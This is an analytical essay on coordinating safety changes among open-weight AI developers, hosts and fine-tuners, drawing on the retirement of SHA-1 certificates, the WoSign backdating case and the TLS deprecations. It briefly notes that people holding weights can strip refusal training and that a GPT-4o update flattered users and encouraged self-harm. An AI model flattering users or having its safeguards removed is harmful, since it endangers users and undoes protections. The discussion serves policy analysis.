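# Can open-weight AI communities coordinate safety changes without a central authority?

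## Open-weight models, the people who build on them, and the problem of changing together

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are numbers, and training adjusts billions or even trillions of them until the model predicts text, draws pictures or writes code well. They store everything the model has learned, so anyone with the weights file and freely available software to run it has the whole model, just as the company that trained it does.

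The strongest models are closed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their best models private, and people use those models over the internet. Other developers publish their weights, among them Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba in China and Amazon in the United States. People often call these models "open source", but People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains that in AI the phrase mostly means open weights. The training data usually stays private. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Anyone who wanted to make a model safer by retraining it on cleaner data would therefore need material that only its developer has.

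Users have good reasons to want open weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several: an organisation can run the model privately, adapt it to its own task, and rely on it knowing that no provider can change or withdraw it. That last advantage also means that no provider can make the model safer. A safety improvement spreads only as far as thousands of separate companies, volunteers and hobbyists choose to adopt it. Other decentralized technical communities have made burdensome changes this way, including the companies behind web security, the operators of the Ethereum blockchain and the maintainers of the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds has the final say on what enters the official kernel, but he cannot make anyone install it. Whether open-weight communities can make such changes too depends on who does what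 in them and who gains from a change.

### From developer to user

One example of an open-weight model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model with about half a billion parameters, released by Alibaba in September 2024. Alibaba, its developer, chose the training data, paid for the computing, and trained the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. It then uploaded the weights to a host, a site that stores models for download or runs them for others. The largest host is Hugging Face, which grew to 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, according to its spring survey (Hugging Face, 2026).

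The next step is compression, known technically as quantization. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with half a billion parameters takes up about a gigabyte. Rounding each parameter to a coarser value, often four bits, shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size but loses some accuracy. One compressed copy of Alibaba's model is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct-q4f16_1-MLC. The suffix refers to the four-bit rounding and to MLC, software that runs models on phones and in web browsers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records and found this copy among the ten most downloaded models created in the year to August 2025. It accounted for 0.9 percent of downloads, compared with 1.0 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a flagship model more than a thousand times its size.

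A fine-tuner trains the published model on more examples, for example to improve its Thai, teach it a company's products, or stop it refusing requests. The result is called a derivative, a term that also covers compressed copies and merges of several models. Fine-tuners often upload their derivatives to the same host, where other people compress or fine-tune them again. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family, and over 200,000 models when everything tagged Qwen was included. By August the number was above 300,000, according to Rai (2026), reporting for Bloomberg.

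To run any of these files, a user needs inference software, which loads the weights and computes the answers. Its developers set the defaults, meaning what the software does when the user chooses nothing. These include which file formats it opens, whether it warns about a risky file, and which version of a model it fetches. Most people never change them. Someone who types a question into an app may not know which developer trained the model, let alone who compressed it.

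Very large models reach their users by a shorter route. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at four bits each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes. No ordinary computer can run a model that size, so most people who want it pay a host to run it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling the model because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies' machines carry some of that load, which gives Moonshot a commercial reason to be open. A safety rule that made its model less attractive to those companies would work against that interest.

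These parties are separate, often in different countries, and usually have no contract with one another beyond the model's licence. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that, as a result, any single participant in the chain can introduce harmful behaviour, and that when harm follows it is hard to establish who is responsible.

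### Why nobody can recall a published copy

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone, which it could do because the model ran on machines it controlled. OpenAI cannot do the same for every downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over 3 million downloads a month.

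A downloaded model is a file on somebody's disk, and it runs without any connection to its developer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer running its own model can do: monitor use, limit its rate, investigate abuse, cut off a user, update the safeguards and shut the model down. The developer can do none of these things to a downloaded copy. It can publish a corrected version, but each holder of the old one has to hear about the new version, decide it is worth switching to, test it and install it.

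Derivatives are even harder to correct. A fine-tuned model usually has its own altered weights, so a correction to the original cannot simply be applied to it like a software patch. The fine-tuner has to repeat the training on the corrected model, and then anyone who compressed the old version has to compress the new one. If the fine-tuner has moved on, probably nobody will do this work. The developer also cannot rely on safeguards built in before release. A user can switch off any external filter, and AISI notes that a person with the weights can often easily reverse refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

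These concerns extend beyond critics of open release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation in China, and Z.ai, one of the leading open-weight developers. They describe release as a one-way step because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. They add that fixes work only where downstream developers voluntarily adopt them.

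Hosts can still delist a model, and Casper and colleagues accept that ending service can make it much less accessible, even though existing copies survive. Hugging Face also reports that interest in a model peaks almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, so a developer who improves its next model can reach much of its audience within months without recalling anything. But this works only for users who want the newest model. Someone who prefers last year's version because it lacks a safeguard can keep it forever. Some outdated automatic programs also keep downloading old models. Longpre and colleagues found so many of these downloads for pre-2023 models that they had to filter them out to see what people were really using.

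### Few sources, many publishers

How many people would have to agree to a change? Longpre and colleagues offer the best data on this, covering 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted no more than one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. Half the traffic went to a tiny minority: 2,875 models took 49.6 percent of all downloads. (Hugging Face gives the same percentage for the top 200 models, which looks like a misreading. The researchers took the top 200 for each of 265 weeks, and those lists together came to 2,875.)

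Downloads are more scattered by country. Among models created in the year to August 2025, Chinese organisations had 17.1 percent of downloads, American organisations 15.8 percent, unaffiliated individual users 33.8 percent, and international or online groups 23.8 percent. Hugging Face puts the Chinese share over the past year much higher, at 41 percent. The two figures may be closer than they look, since excluding the users and groups that have no country raises China's share from 17.1 percent to about 40 percent. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) dates Chinese open models' overtaking of their Western counterparts to the summer of 2025 and finds that the lead has widened since.

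Many model downloads come from intermediaries. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three groups that mainly repackage other developers' models (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) accounted for over 22 percent of recent downloads. Models that DeepSeek and Qwen published under their own names accounted for 14 percent combined.

However, counting by publisher hides how much of this activity builds on a few original models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, citing the ATOM data, says that Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and adaptations rose from 1 percent in January 2024 to 69 percent in February 2026. Sequoia is an investor with an interest in the subject, but the upward trend fits Hugging Face's derivative counts. If the figure is roughly right, a change Alibaba makes to its next base model could reach most new derivatives without anyone consulting the fine-tuners. Tens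 of thousands of people would have to cooperate on a change that fine-tuners must make themselves.

The field of top open-weight models is small. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as the best on December 3, 2026, 93 days after a closed model first reached its score. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Those lags come from a single general index, and results differ on other indexes. Artificial Analysis (2026), which produces that index, launched a harder set of tests in October, mostly using questions that developers cannot see in advance. The gap between the best closed model and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 points on the old version and 12 on the new. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi's weights at that point, and the best downloadable models, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, trailed the best closed model by 26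 points. Open-weight models may do somewhat better on familiar public tests than on unfamiliar work.

For hacking skills, which matter more to safety than a general score, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at 6 to 7 months in October. AISI treats this interval as time for defenders to prepare. It is also the time developers have to agree on a safeguard. If they take two years, people will already have had downloaded models with the capability in question for most of that period.

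### When it pays to change

Safety changes can protect the person who makes them, other people, or both. Older model files could carry hidden code that ran on the computer of whoever opened them, so users who moved to a safer format such as safetensors protected their own machines. A developer that removes knowledge useful for making a biological weapon, for instance by filtering the training data, bears the expense and perhaps ends up with a model that is worse at biology. The benefit goes to the people the weapon would have harmed, who are not the developer's customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says more generally that AI developers bear only some of the potential harm from the risks they create. A company that keeps a model's safeguards intact during fine-tuning protects the public and also avoids being embarrassed by its own chatbot.

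A simple rule captures the difference. A participant adopts a change when

private benefit + benefit from others' adoption + penalty avoided > cost.

The private benefit is what a participant would gain from adopting the change if nobody else did. The second term grows as others join. A new file format, for example, becomes more useful as more software can read it. The penalty is what the participant would lose by refusing, such as access to a host or a market.

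Suppose ten participants can each adopt a change. Each adopter loses 5 points but gains 1 for adopting, plus 1 more for every other participant that has adopted.

| Others who have adopted | Benefit to the next adopter | Net gain | Net gain if refusing costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −4 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 9 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

Nobody adopts first, because the first to adopt would lose 5 and gain only 1. Yet if all ten adopted, each would be 5 better off than before. The tipping point is five adopters, after which anyone who hasn't adopted gains by doing so. A penalty of 5 for refusing makes adopting worthwhile even alone, because the adopter gains 1 and avoids the penalty, which together outweigh the 5 lost by adopting.

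The penalty can be temporary. The first participant needs a penalty of more than 4 to adopt, the second more than 3, and so on down to the sixth, who needs none. Once six have adopted, each has five fellow adopters and would stay even if the penalty were removed. Lowering the cost of adopting also works. If inference software uses the new format by default and converts old files automatically, the cost may fall below 1, and then everyone adopts without waiting for others. Real participants also differ in size, so a host as large as Hugging Face may help the others as much by adopting as several of the ten would together.

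Now suppose the benefit goes entirely to third parties. The first two terms of the rule become zero, so participants have reason to adopt only if the penalty exceeds the cost. The number of other adopters no longer matters, so there is no tipping point. A penalty of 5 is no longer enough, because it only equals the cost. The penalty has to be larger and reach every participant, and if the cost recurs, the penalty has to stay in place permanently. The size of the public benefit does not help. If each adoption spared outsiders harm worth 20, ten adoptions would cost 50 and prevent harm worth 200, but still nobody would have a private reason to begin.

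The rule simplifies developers' motives. Some developers care about strangers or about their reputation, and we can count that as a private benefit. But then the outcome depends on which developers happen to care, and how much.

### Who can supply the penalty

Open-weight AI has no central authority that can compel every participant. A government can bind developers and hosts within its borders, but the leading developers are in at least two rival countries, and more than half of recent downloads in the Longpre data were of models from publishers not linked to any country.

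A gatekeeper controls something others need and can refuse it to those who do not comply. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, since a model it declines to list loses much of its audience. A gatekeeper's power depends on how much others need what it controls, so Hugging Face has leverage over a fine-tuner who wants to reach millions of people but almost none over one who is content to share a file within a small group.

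A convener brings participants together and drafts rules but cannot enforce them. Concordia AI has acted as one, co-hosting workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai in 2026 before it published its framework with Z.ai. Any developer can ignore the framework without penalty. Still, in the ten-player example, a convener could have solved the problem without penalties by persuading six participants to switch on the same day, because each would have switched alongside five others and come out ahead. But a convener cannot create a reason to switch when the benefit goes only to third parties.

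Some safety changes pose a weakest-link problem, in which one developer who doesn't adopt the change can undo the benefit of everyone else's adoption. If nine developers remove a dangerous capability from their models and a tenth publishes an equally capable model that keeps it, anyone who wants the capability can download the tenth developer's model.

The same can happen further down the chain. Tse and colleagues observe that once one person has stripped a model's safeguards and shared the result, that single modification can reach many users. They also note that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes serious computing power and expertise, so the danger at the frontier comes mainly from well-resourced actors. A holdout's model has to be good enough to matter, and in late 2026 only a handful of developers can publish a model near the frontier. They might conceivably agree on something,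 but they would not have long. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less, and by then many more people could be the holdout.

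## How browsers ended SHA-1 certificates

Websites prove their identity with digital certificates, which dozens of competing companies in many countries issue to millions of site owners. In 2014 many of those certificates still depended on SHA-1, a mathematical function that cryptographers had known to be weak since 2005. Replacing it took work, and some sites lost visitors as a result. No government could order every issuer to replace it, and nobody had yet publicly carried out the feared attack. Yet by early 2017 SHA-1 had almost disappeared from the public web, mainly because a few browser makers refused to keep accepting it.

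### What a collision lets an attacker forge

When someone opens their bank's website, the browser has to check that the computer answering belongs to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a small file containing its domain name, a cryptographic key and the dates between which the certificate is valid. A certificate authority (CA) signs the file after checking that the applicant controls the domain. *WoSign and StartCom*, a report by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, explains that the CA signs a hash, a fixed-length summary computed with a hash function, rather than the full text. The browser computes the hash again and checks that the signature matches it.

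SHA-1 reduces a file of any length to a 160-bit hash, and changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash. But there are more possible files than hashes, so some files must share one. Certificates that rely on SHA-1 are safe only as long as nobody can find such a pair, known as a collision. An attacker who can find collisions prepares two certificates with the same hash, one for a site the attacker owns and one for a bank's site. The certificate authority checks that the attacker owns the first site and signs that certificate. The attacker then copies the signature onto the second certificate, where it is also valid because the hashes match, and can pose as the bank.

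Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, describes a worse attack on MD5, an older hash function, in *SHA-1 Deprecation* (2015). In 2008, researchers forged an intermediate certificate, which can be used to sign other certificates. They could have used it to impersonate any site on the internet.

A bank or other site that replaces its SHA-1 certificate early pays for the switch but gains almost no safety. As long as browsers accept SHA-1 and some certificate authority (CA) still signs with it, an attacker can try to forge a SHA-1 certificate in the site's name. This is a weakest-link problem, because the attacker needs only one careless CA.

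### Browser makers as gatekeepers

A browser trusts a CA only if the CA is on a list built into the browser or the operating system. Microsoft, Mozilla, Apple and Google decide which CAs to include. Microsoft requires CAs to be audited every year and reserves the right to leave one out "for any reason or no reason at all". If a CA is removed, visitors to its customers' sites see an error page, so the CA can sell few certificates.

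CAs and browser makers write common rules, the Baseline Requirements, in a voluntary association, the CA/Browser Forum. The forum only convenes its members, and the rules have force because browser makers insist on them. A CA that breaks a rule gets a "qualified" (not clean) audit report and has to answer for it to the people who keep the lists of trusted CAs.

Browser makers were slow to use this power. In *Intent to Deprecate*, a message proposing a SHA-1 policy to Chrome's developers, Google engineer Ryan Sleevi (2014) recounts the history of MD5. Cryptographers had found MD5 weak by 1995 and had nearly broken it by 2004. Researchers obtained their fraudulent certificate in 2008, but Chrome did not drop MD5 until December 2011. About 5 percent of the internet still used it when browsers retired it, and the share was much higher among security products that companies install on their own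 networks. Google (2014) adds that the removal caught businesses and schools unprepared because their proxy software, from leading vendors, still relied on MD5. Sleevi concluded that CAs and software vendors would keep using a weak algorithm for as long as browsers supported it.

### A recommendation without a date

The first Baseline Requirements, in 2011, recommended that CAs move off SHA-1 as soon as possible, but set no date and allowed its use until browsers widely supported the replacement, SHA-256. Three years later, CAs were still selling SHA-1 certificates. Sleevi, drawing on discussions in the forum, gave a commercial reason: a CA that refused to issue them would lose its customers to one that still did. In the adoption rule's terms, the first mover's cost included lost business, and no penalty for waiting offset it.

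Sleevi worked for a browser maker and was hardly neutral, but the CAs' own messages from March 2014 fit this account. In the discussion *SHA1 Deprecation Ballot*, Beattie (2014) saw no need for the rules to say when CAs should stop issuing SHA-1 certificates, and considered it the CAs' own problem if they issued lots of certificates that browsers would later reject. Wilson (2014) circulated a draft for the CA DigiCert that exempted systems that would fail without SHA-1 and were expensive to replace. Eddy Nigg of StartCom, a small Israeli CA, instead wanted one exact date that was binding on everyone.

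In November 2013, Microsoft (2013) told the certificate authorities (CAs) in its programme to stop issuing SHA-1 certificates after 1 January 2016, and said Windows would stop accepting them a year later. But Microsoft had left itself room to change the plan, and Sleevi believed CAs were not taking it seriously.

Of all the certificates Google had seen between 2012 and 2014, about 14 percent used SHA-1 and would remain valid past the start of 2016, including 6.2 percent that would remain valid past the start of 2017. In the data for 2012 and 2013, the shares had been 9.6 and 4.13 percent. These figures include certificates that CAs had since revoked, so they overstate what was in use, but they were rising when they should have been falling. If a CA kept selling 39-month SHA-1 certificates until the end of 2015, some would remain valid until 2019.

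In the same data, about a dozen organisations had issued 92 percent of the SHA-1 certificates valid past the start of 2016, and about seven had issued 92 percent of those valid past the start of 2017. If these few organisations switched to selling SHA-256 certificates, most site owners would get one at their next renewal without needing to understand hash functions.

### Warnings that grew worse

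In a message in August 2014, Sleevi proposed that Chrome start warning visitors about SHA-1 sites long before it blocked them. On 5 September Google published a schedule under which the warning a visitor saw depended on when the site's certificate would expire.

| Chrome version | Expires January–May 2016 | Expires June–December 2016 | Expires 2017 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 (November 2014) | No warning | No warning | Padlock with yellow triangle |
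| 40 (after the holidays) | No warning | Padlock with yellow triangle | Blank page icon, as for an unencrypted site |
| 41 (early 2015) | Padlock with yellow triangle | Padlock with yellow triangle | Red X and struck-through address |

None of these warnings blocked a page. A site could avoid them all by moving to SHA-256 or by using a SHA-1 certificate that expired before 2016, and Sleevi expected any respected CA to exchange the certificate for free. The schedule reversed the commercial pressure on CAs, because a three-year SHA-1 certificate, previously the safe product to sell, now made the customer's site look broken.

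The comments under Google's announcement offer a small sign that this worked. One administrator complained that InCommon, a large CA group, still signed everything with SHA-1. Another InCommon customer then reported that the group would support SHA-2, the family of functions that includes SHA-256, from 22 September. That was less than three weeks after Google published the schedule, though InCommon may already have been planning the change.

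### What the CAs objected to

The CA Security Council's *Google Plans to Deprecate SHA-1 Certificates* (2014) presented the joint position of the seven largest CAs, which supported leaving SHA-1 but wanted Chrome to keep to Microsoft's dates. They argued that twelve weeks' notice was too short and that the first warnings would arrive just before the Christmas shopping season, when many large sites allow no changes to their systems. A certificate manager at Verizon described a bank whose staff would have to replace 35,000 certificates at six times their normal pace. Sleevi answered that CAs had known what Google wanted since February. Trend Micro's representative replied that no CA had heard of this specific policy before August.

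Bruce Morton of the CA Entrust made a better, mathematical argument. A collision attack needs a CA to sign something new, so it would stop working if every CA stopped signing with SHA-1 at the start of 2016. To abuse an older certificate, an attacker would have to find a second file matching its existing hash, which is far harder than finding any two files that match. Morton thought this was unlikely to happen before the last SHA-1 certificates expired in 2019, so he saw no reason for Chrome to warn people about them.

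Sleevi replied that a browser cannot tell when a CA signed a certificate. The CA sets the start date itself, and CAs regularly wrote false ones, sometimes to get around browser checks. Stopping issuance would therefore protect users only if every CA was honest about dates, and within a year and a half one CA had falsified them.

Other critics thought the warnings were misleading. Ben Wilson of DigiCert found a red strike-through excessive for an algorithm that nobody had publicly broken. Site owners noticed that Google's own sites still used SHA-1 but escaped the warnings because Google renewed its certificates every three months. One of them predicted that warnings about safe sites would teach people to ignore warnings. They had a point, since a site with a red X in early 2015 was no more dangerous to visit than Google's. The warnings were meant to make site owners replace their certificates.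 Google softened the first stage by replacing the "insecure" label in Sleevi's proposal with a yellow triangle, but it did not postpone that stage.

### The vote, and the end of support

In October 2014 the CA/Browser Forum voted to ban new SHA-1 certificates from 1 January 2016. The ban needed two-thirds of the votes cast by CAs and more than half of those cast by browser makers. Twenty-three CAs and four browser makers voted for it, and one CA voted against. The forum's *Ballot 118* (2014) gives only one reason for the change, which is that software makers had already announced they were dropping SHA-1. The rule thus kept CAs from undercutting one another before the date, which Microsoft had chosen.

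The only opponent was SECOM, a Japanese CA. Kamo (2014) explained in *Ballot 118* that only half of Japan's mobile phones could handle the new certificates, so the other half would lose access to online shops. The ban passed anyway and applied to SECOM too.

CAs did win one concession. Yiu (2014), writing for Microsoft in *Ballot 118*, recalled that Wilson had changed the draft from saying CAs "must not" issue SHA-1 certificates valid into 2017 to saying they "should not", because some CAs might need more time. WoSign, a Chinese CA that had voted for the ban, therefore broke no rule when it issued 1,132 such certificates in seven weeks of early 2015, a figure given in Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*.

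In late 2015, Cloudflare estimated that producing a SHA-1 collision cost about $700,000 and expected the price to fall to $43,000 by 2021. CIO's *Google joins Mozilla, Microsoft in pushing for early SHA-1 crypto cutoff* reported that browser makers were considering moving their cut-off up to July 2016 after new research that autumn. They kept the 2017 date. Chrome 56 stopped trusting public SHA-1 certificates in late January 2017, and Firefox finished its phase-out in March. Microsoft followed in May, according to its *Windows Enforcement of SHA1 Certificates*.

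In January 2016 Mozilla tried to reject newly issued SHA-1 certificates, which cut off people whose networks passed all their traffic through a security appliance that used SHA-1. Before the final removal, Mozilla therefore tested for such appliances among its users, found none that the change would break, and then switched SHA-1 off for a growing share of users. At that point, in January 2017, only 0.09 percent of Firefox connections still went to SHA-1 sites. PKI Consortium's *2017* cites a Netcraft survey from the same month in which 1.0 percent of 13 million certificates used SHA-1.

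In 2014 Google said that it wanted the web to stop using SHA-1 before anyone demonstrated an attack. On 23 February 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first SHA-1 collision, two different PDF files with the same hash. Chrome had stopped accepting SHA-1 certificates four weeks earlier. With MD5, it had done so only three years after an attack was demonstrated.

Sites moved off SHA-1 in large part because certificates expire. Every site owner had to return to a certificate authority within a few years, and by 2016 the authorities offered only SHA-256 certificates. Downloaded models don't expire, so their users have no such deadline for replacing them.

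### Who paid

Ending SHA-1 did the most harm to people who had no vote in the forum. In late 2015 Cloudflare tested the browsers connecting to its network and found that 1.69 percent could not read SHA-2 certificates. That came to more than 37 million people, mostly on old Windows machines and Android phones. The share was below 1 percent in North America and Western Europe, but 6.08 percent in China, 5.39 percent in Cameroon and 5.25 percent in Yemen. These users could not always fix the problem by upgrading. When Mozilla moved its own site to SHA-2, Firefox downloads fell because people with old browsers could no longer reach the download page.

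Cloudflare and Facebook proposed a class of "Legacy Verified" certificates, which would let a site send a SHA-1 certificate to old browsers as long as it sent SHA-256 to modern ones. Browser makers did not adopt the proposal. PKI Consortium's *What Will Happen With SHA-1 and Browser Users on January 1st, 2016* argued that the new ban would change little for users of old browsers, since 84.1 percent of the 200,000 most popular sites already used SHA-2. Many of these users had installed Firefox, which could read the new certificates on old versions of Windows. The argument may be right about Windows users, but it applies less to people with old phones.

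Companies with old equipment got more help, perhaps because there were few of them and they identified themselves in their requests. In February 2016 the payment processor WorldPay requested eight SHA-1 certificates to keep its older card terminals working. It could have bought them before the deadline but had not. The browser makers reluctantly let Symantec issue them and accepted that Symantec's next audit would record the rule violation. That summer they agreed on a formal procedure for such requests, and a second processor, TSYS, used it.

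Whalley (2016), in *SHA-1 Certificates in Chrome*, announced a setting that let company administrators keep using privately issued SHA-1 certificates on their internal networks until 2019. This added very little risk for the public, because only that company's machines would trust the certificates. It also avoided opposition from businesses that might otherwise have fought the change.

### How WoSign cheated and lost its place

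WoSign served customers who still wanted SHA-1 by issuing certificates in 2016 and dating them December 2015, so that browsers would accept them and auditors would see no violation. In July 2016, a researcher experimenting with StartCom's software received two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both with a start date of 20 December 2015, and Mozilla began looking for more.

Mozilla found 62 certificates with that date, which was a Sunday. WoSign's staff normally approved this type of certificate by hand on working days, and a chart of the approval times shows a break for lunch. The times on the 62 certificates were spread across all 24 hours. Mozilla thought it unlikely that employees had worked all day and night that Sunday and approved a record number of requests.

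It had proof for six of the certificates. In Google's Certificate Transparency system, CAs submit certificates to public logs. The log returns a signed timestamp, which the CA can place inside the certificate before signing it, so the finished certificate cannot be older than the timestamp. The six were of an expensive type for which Chrome required timestamps, and their timestamps were between 10 and 28 days later than the dates WoSign had written in them. One certificate dated 20 December had a timestamp of 18 January. Among WoSign's 892 other certificates of this type, the gap never exceeded 51 hours.

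The logs also led to StartCom, the CA whose representative had asked for a single date binding on everyone. WoSign had bought StartCom in November 2015 without telling the browser makers. Tyro, an Australian payment processor, had a SHA-1 certificate that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a new SHA-1 certificate for Tyro, issued by StartCom, appeared in the logs. It was dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website had been closed for an upgrade. Mozilla concluded that Tyro had urgently needed a SHA-1 certificate and that StartCom had backdated one so that Tyro could avoid the public exceptions procedure.

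WoSign at first denied backdating and blamed a software bug for the six certificates. PKI Consortium (2016) reports that it later admitted to 64 cases, which would match Mozilla's 62 plus a pair for Tyro. WoSign had earlier offered to issue certificates only for the Chinese market, but Mozilla refused, saying its users in China deserved the same protection as anyone else. Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* announced that Firefox would reject new certificates from both companies. Apple and Google reached similar conclusions. Mozilla's proposal kept the two companies out for at least a year, and to return they would need to undergo new audits and log every certificate they issued.

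Even here, Mozilla kept trusting the certificates that WoSign and StartCom had already issued, because rejecting them would have broken many sites whose owners had done nothing wrong. To reject only new certificates, it had to rely on their start dates, which WoSign could falsify again. Mozilla therefore threatened to drop both companies permanently if anyone found another backdated certificate, and relied on the public to keep watching the logs.

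### The last uses

In January 2026 the forum voted to end the remaining uses of SHA-1 signatures. CAs voted 26 to 0 and browser makers 4 to 0, with SECOM now in favour. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC097* (2026), CAs had never revoked some intermediate certificates they had signed with SHA-1, and they still used it to sign some of their lists of revoked certificates. They had until 15 September 2026 to revoke those intermediates and stop signing new lists with SHA-1.

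The vote came fifteen years after the forum first recommended leaving SHA-1 and nine years after Chrome stopped accepting it for websites. It was unanimous, probably because hardly anyone still had anything to lose. Within about two years, site owners had replaced the certificates that Chrome marked as unsafe, because their visitors could see the warnings. The remaining uses of SHA-1 apparently caused visitors no trouble, so no customer pressed a CA to remove them, and they stayed until Google's staff looked for them and proposed a rule.

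## How old TLS versions were retired and certificate lifetimes shortened

Browsers and websites encrypt what they send each other using TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind every address that begins with https. A certificate proves a website's identity. In 2020 browser makers removed two old versions of TLS with little argument. The same year they halved the permitted lifetime of certificates, a change that most of the voting certificate authorities (CAs) had rejected ten months earlier.

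### How old and new versions coexist

A TLS connection opens with a short exchange called a handshake. The browser indicates which versions it supports, and the server picks the newest one that both support. If they have none in common, the visitor gets an error page.

Because of this negotiation, sites and browsers don't all have to upgrade at the same time. A site owner who installs a new version immediately gets better protection with every browser that supports it, and keeps the visitors whose browsers don't. Since upgrading benefits the owner early and has few drawbacks, most sites can do it without anyone forcing them.

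Removing an old TLS version is harder than adding a new one. A site owner who switches it off loses visitors with old browsers. A browser maker that does so cuts its users off from old sites and may lose the users who need them. But while the browser and the site both still accept the old version, an attacker who interferes with the handshake may be able to push them back to it, which is called a downgrade attack.

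### Four browser makers and one deadline

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body that writes internet standards, had recommended TLS 1.2 since 2008. Ten years later, browsers still accepted TLS 1.0, which dated from 1999, and TLS 1.1. Both relied on the broken hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. In October 2018, Google, Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple announced in separate but similar posts that they would drop both versions in early 2020.

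Few connections still used TLS 1.0 and 1.1. *Modernizing Transport Security* (Benjamin, 2018) reports that the two versions together made up 0.5 percent of Chrome's encrypted connections, and BetaNews' *Bye bye, TLS 1.0 and 1.1* quotes Mozilla's figure of 0.1 percent for TLS 1.1 alone. There was also no emergency. According to Information Security News, Microsoft knew of no significant vulnerabilities in its own up-to-date implementations of the old protocols and worried mainly about other companies' software.

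If only one browser stops opening a hospital's old website, users will blame the browser. The shared deadline avoided this problem, because users will blame the website when all four browsers stop opening it in the same season. The four companies needed only some confidence that the others would go through with it, not a penalty or a central authority.

Mozilla planned to raise Firefox's minimum to TLS 1.2 on 10 March 2020, with a button for users who wanted to connect to an old site anyway, according to its *It's the Boot for TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1* (2020). By early April, the browser makers had postponed removing TLS 1.0 and 1.1 because of COVID-19, according to reports collected in Vumetric's *Security News*. prog.world's *IETF officially ends support for TLS 1.0 and 1.1* says Firefox's developers also postponed the change because they feared that Google would back down and leave Firefox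 as the only browser without the old versions. It offers no evidence for this, though the fear would have been reasonable. The browser makers later disabled both versions.

The IETF formally deprecated TLS 1.0 and 1.1 in March 2021 with RFC 8996. According to a late draft, *Deprecating TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1*, various governments and industries already required their members to avoid the old versions. The IETF is a convener and cannot switch off a protocol in anyone's software. On the web, the RFC confirmed what four companies had already done, but it also covered email and other traffic that browser makers do not control.

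### Two failed votes on certificate lifetimes

A site presents a certificate that the browser can only accept or refuse, so a flawed certificate can remain in use until it expires. Mozilla's *Reducing TLS Certificate Lifespans to 398 Days* (2020) attributes the slow retirement of weak hash functions to long certificate lifetimes. Phasing out MD5 certificates took five years and SHA-1 certificates three, because certificates could remain valid that long. A CA can revoke a certificate early, but the site then fails without warning, whereas its owner can plan for an expiry date.

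More frequent renewal means more work for site owners, especially those who install certificates by hand. Site owners are the CAs' customers, and the CAs resisted the change in the CA/Browser Forum for years. As with the SHA-1 ban, a proposal there needed two-thirds of the CA votes to pass.

| Vote | Proposed maximum | CAs for–against (abstaining) | Browser side for–against (abstaining) | Result |
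|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ballot 185, February 2017 | 398 days | 1–24 (3) | 2–2 (1) | Failed |
| SC22, September 2019 | 398 days | 11–20 (2) | 7–0 (0) | Failed |
| SC31, July 2020 | 398 days, among other browser rules | 15–4 (1) | 5–0 (1) | Passed |
| SC-081v3, April 2025 | 47 days, in stages | 25–0 (5) | 4–0 (0) | Passed |

Google's Ryan Sleevi, who had written Chrome's SHA-1 proposal, proposed the first two ballots. Let's Encrypt was the only CA to vote for the CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 185* (2017). Microsoft and the Chinese browser maker Qihoo 360 voted against it, and Apple abstained. Google had warned that if the vote failed, the next step would be to impose the limit through a browser's own rules. In *Ballot 185 (Revised)*, Alden quoted this warning, asked whether Google meant to go ahead whatever the result, and voted no for the CA Comodo, saying that many customers lacked the staff,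 skills or automation to cope.

Sleevi sorted the objections in a message that Richard quotes in full in *Ballot 185*. Eight CAs wanted more than six months' notice, nine thought thirteen months was too short a life for a certificate, and five CAs made both complaints. Thirteen others had suggested no way to improve the proposal. Sleevi replied that a 27-month limit would be "fundamentally unacceptably long". Three weeks after the vote, CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot 193* (2017) cut the maximum from 39 months to 825 days, or about 27 months, on a motion from Chris Bailey of the CA Entrust.

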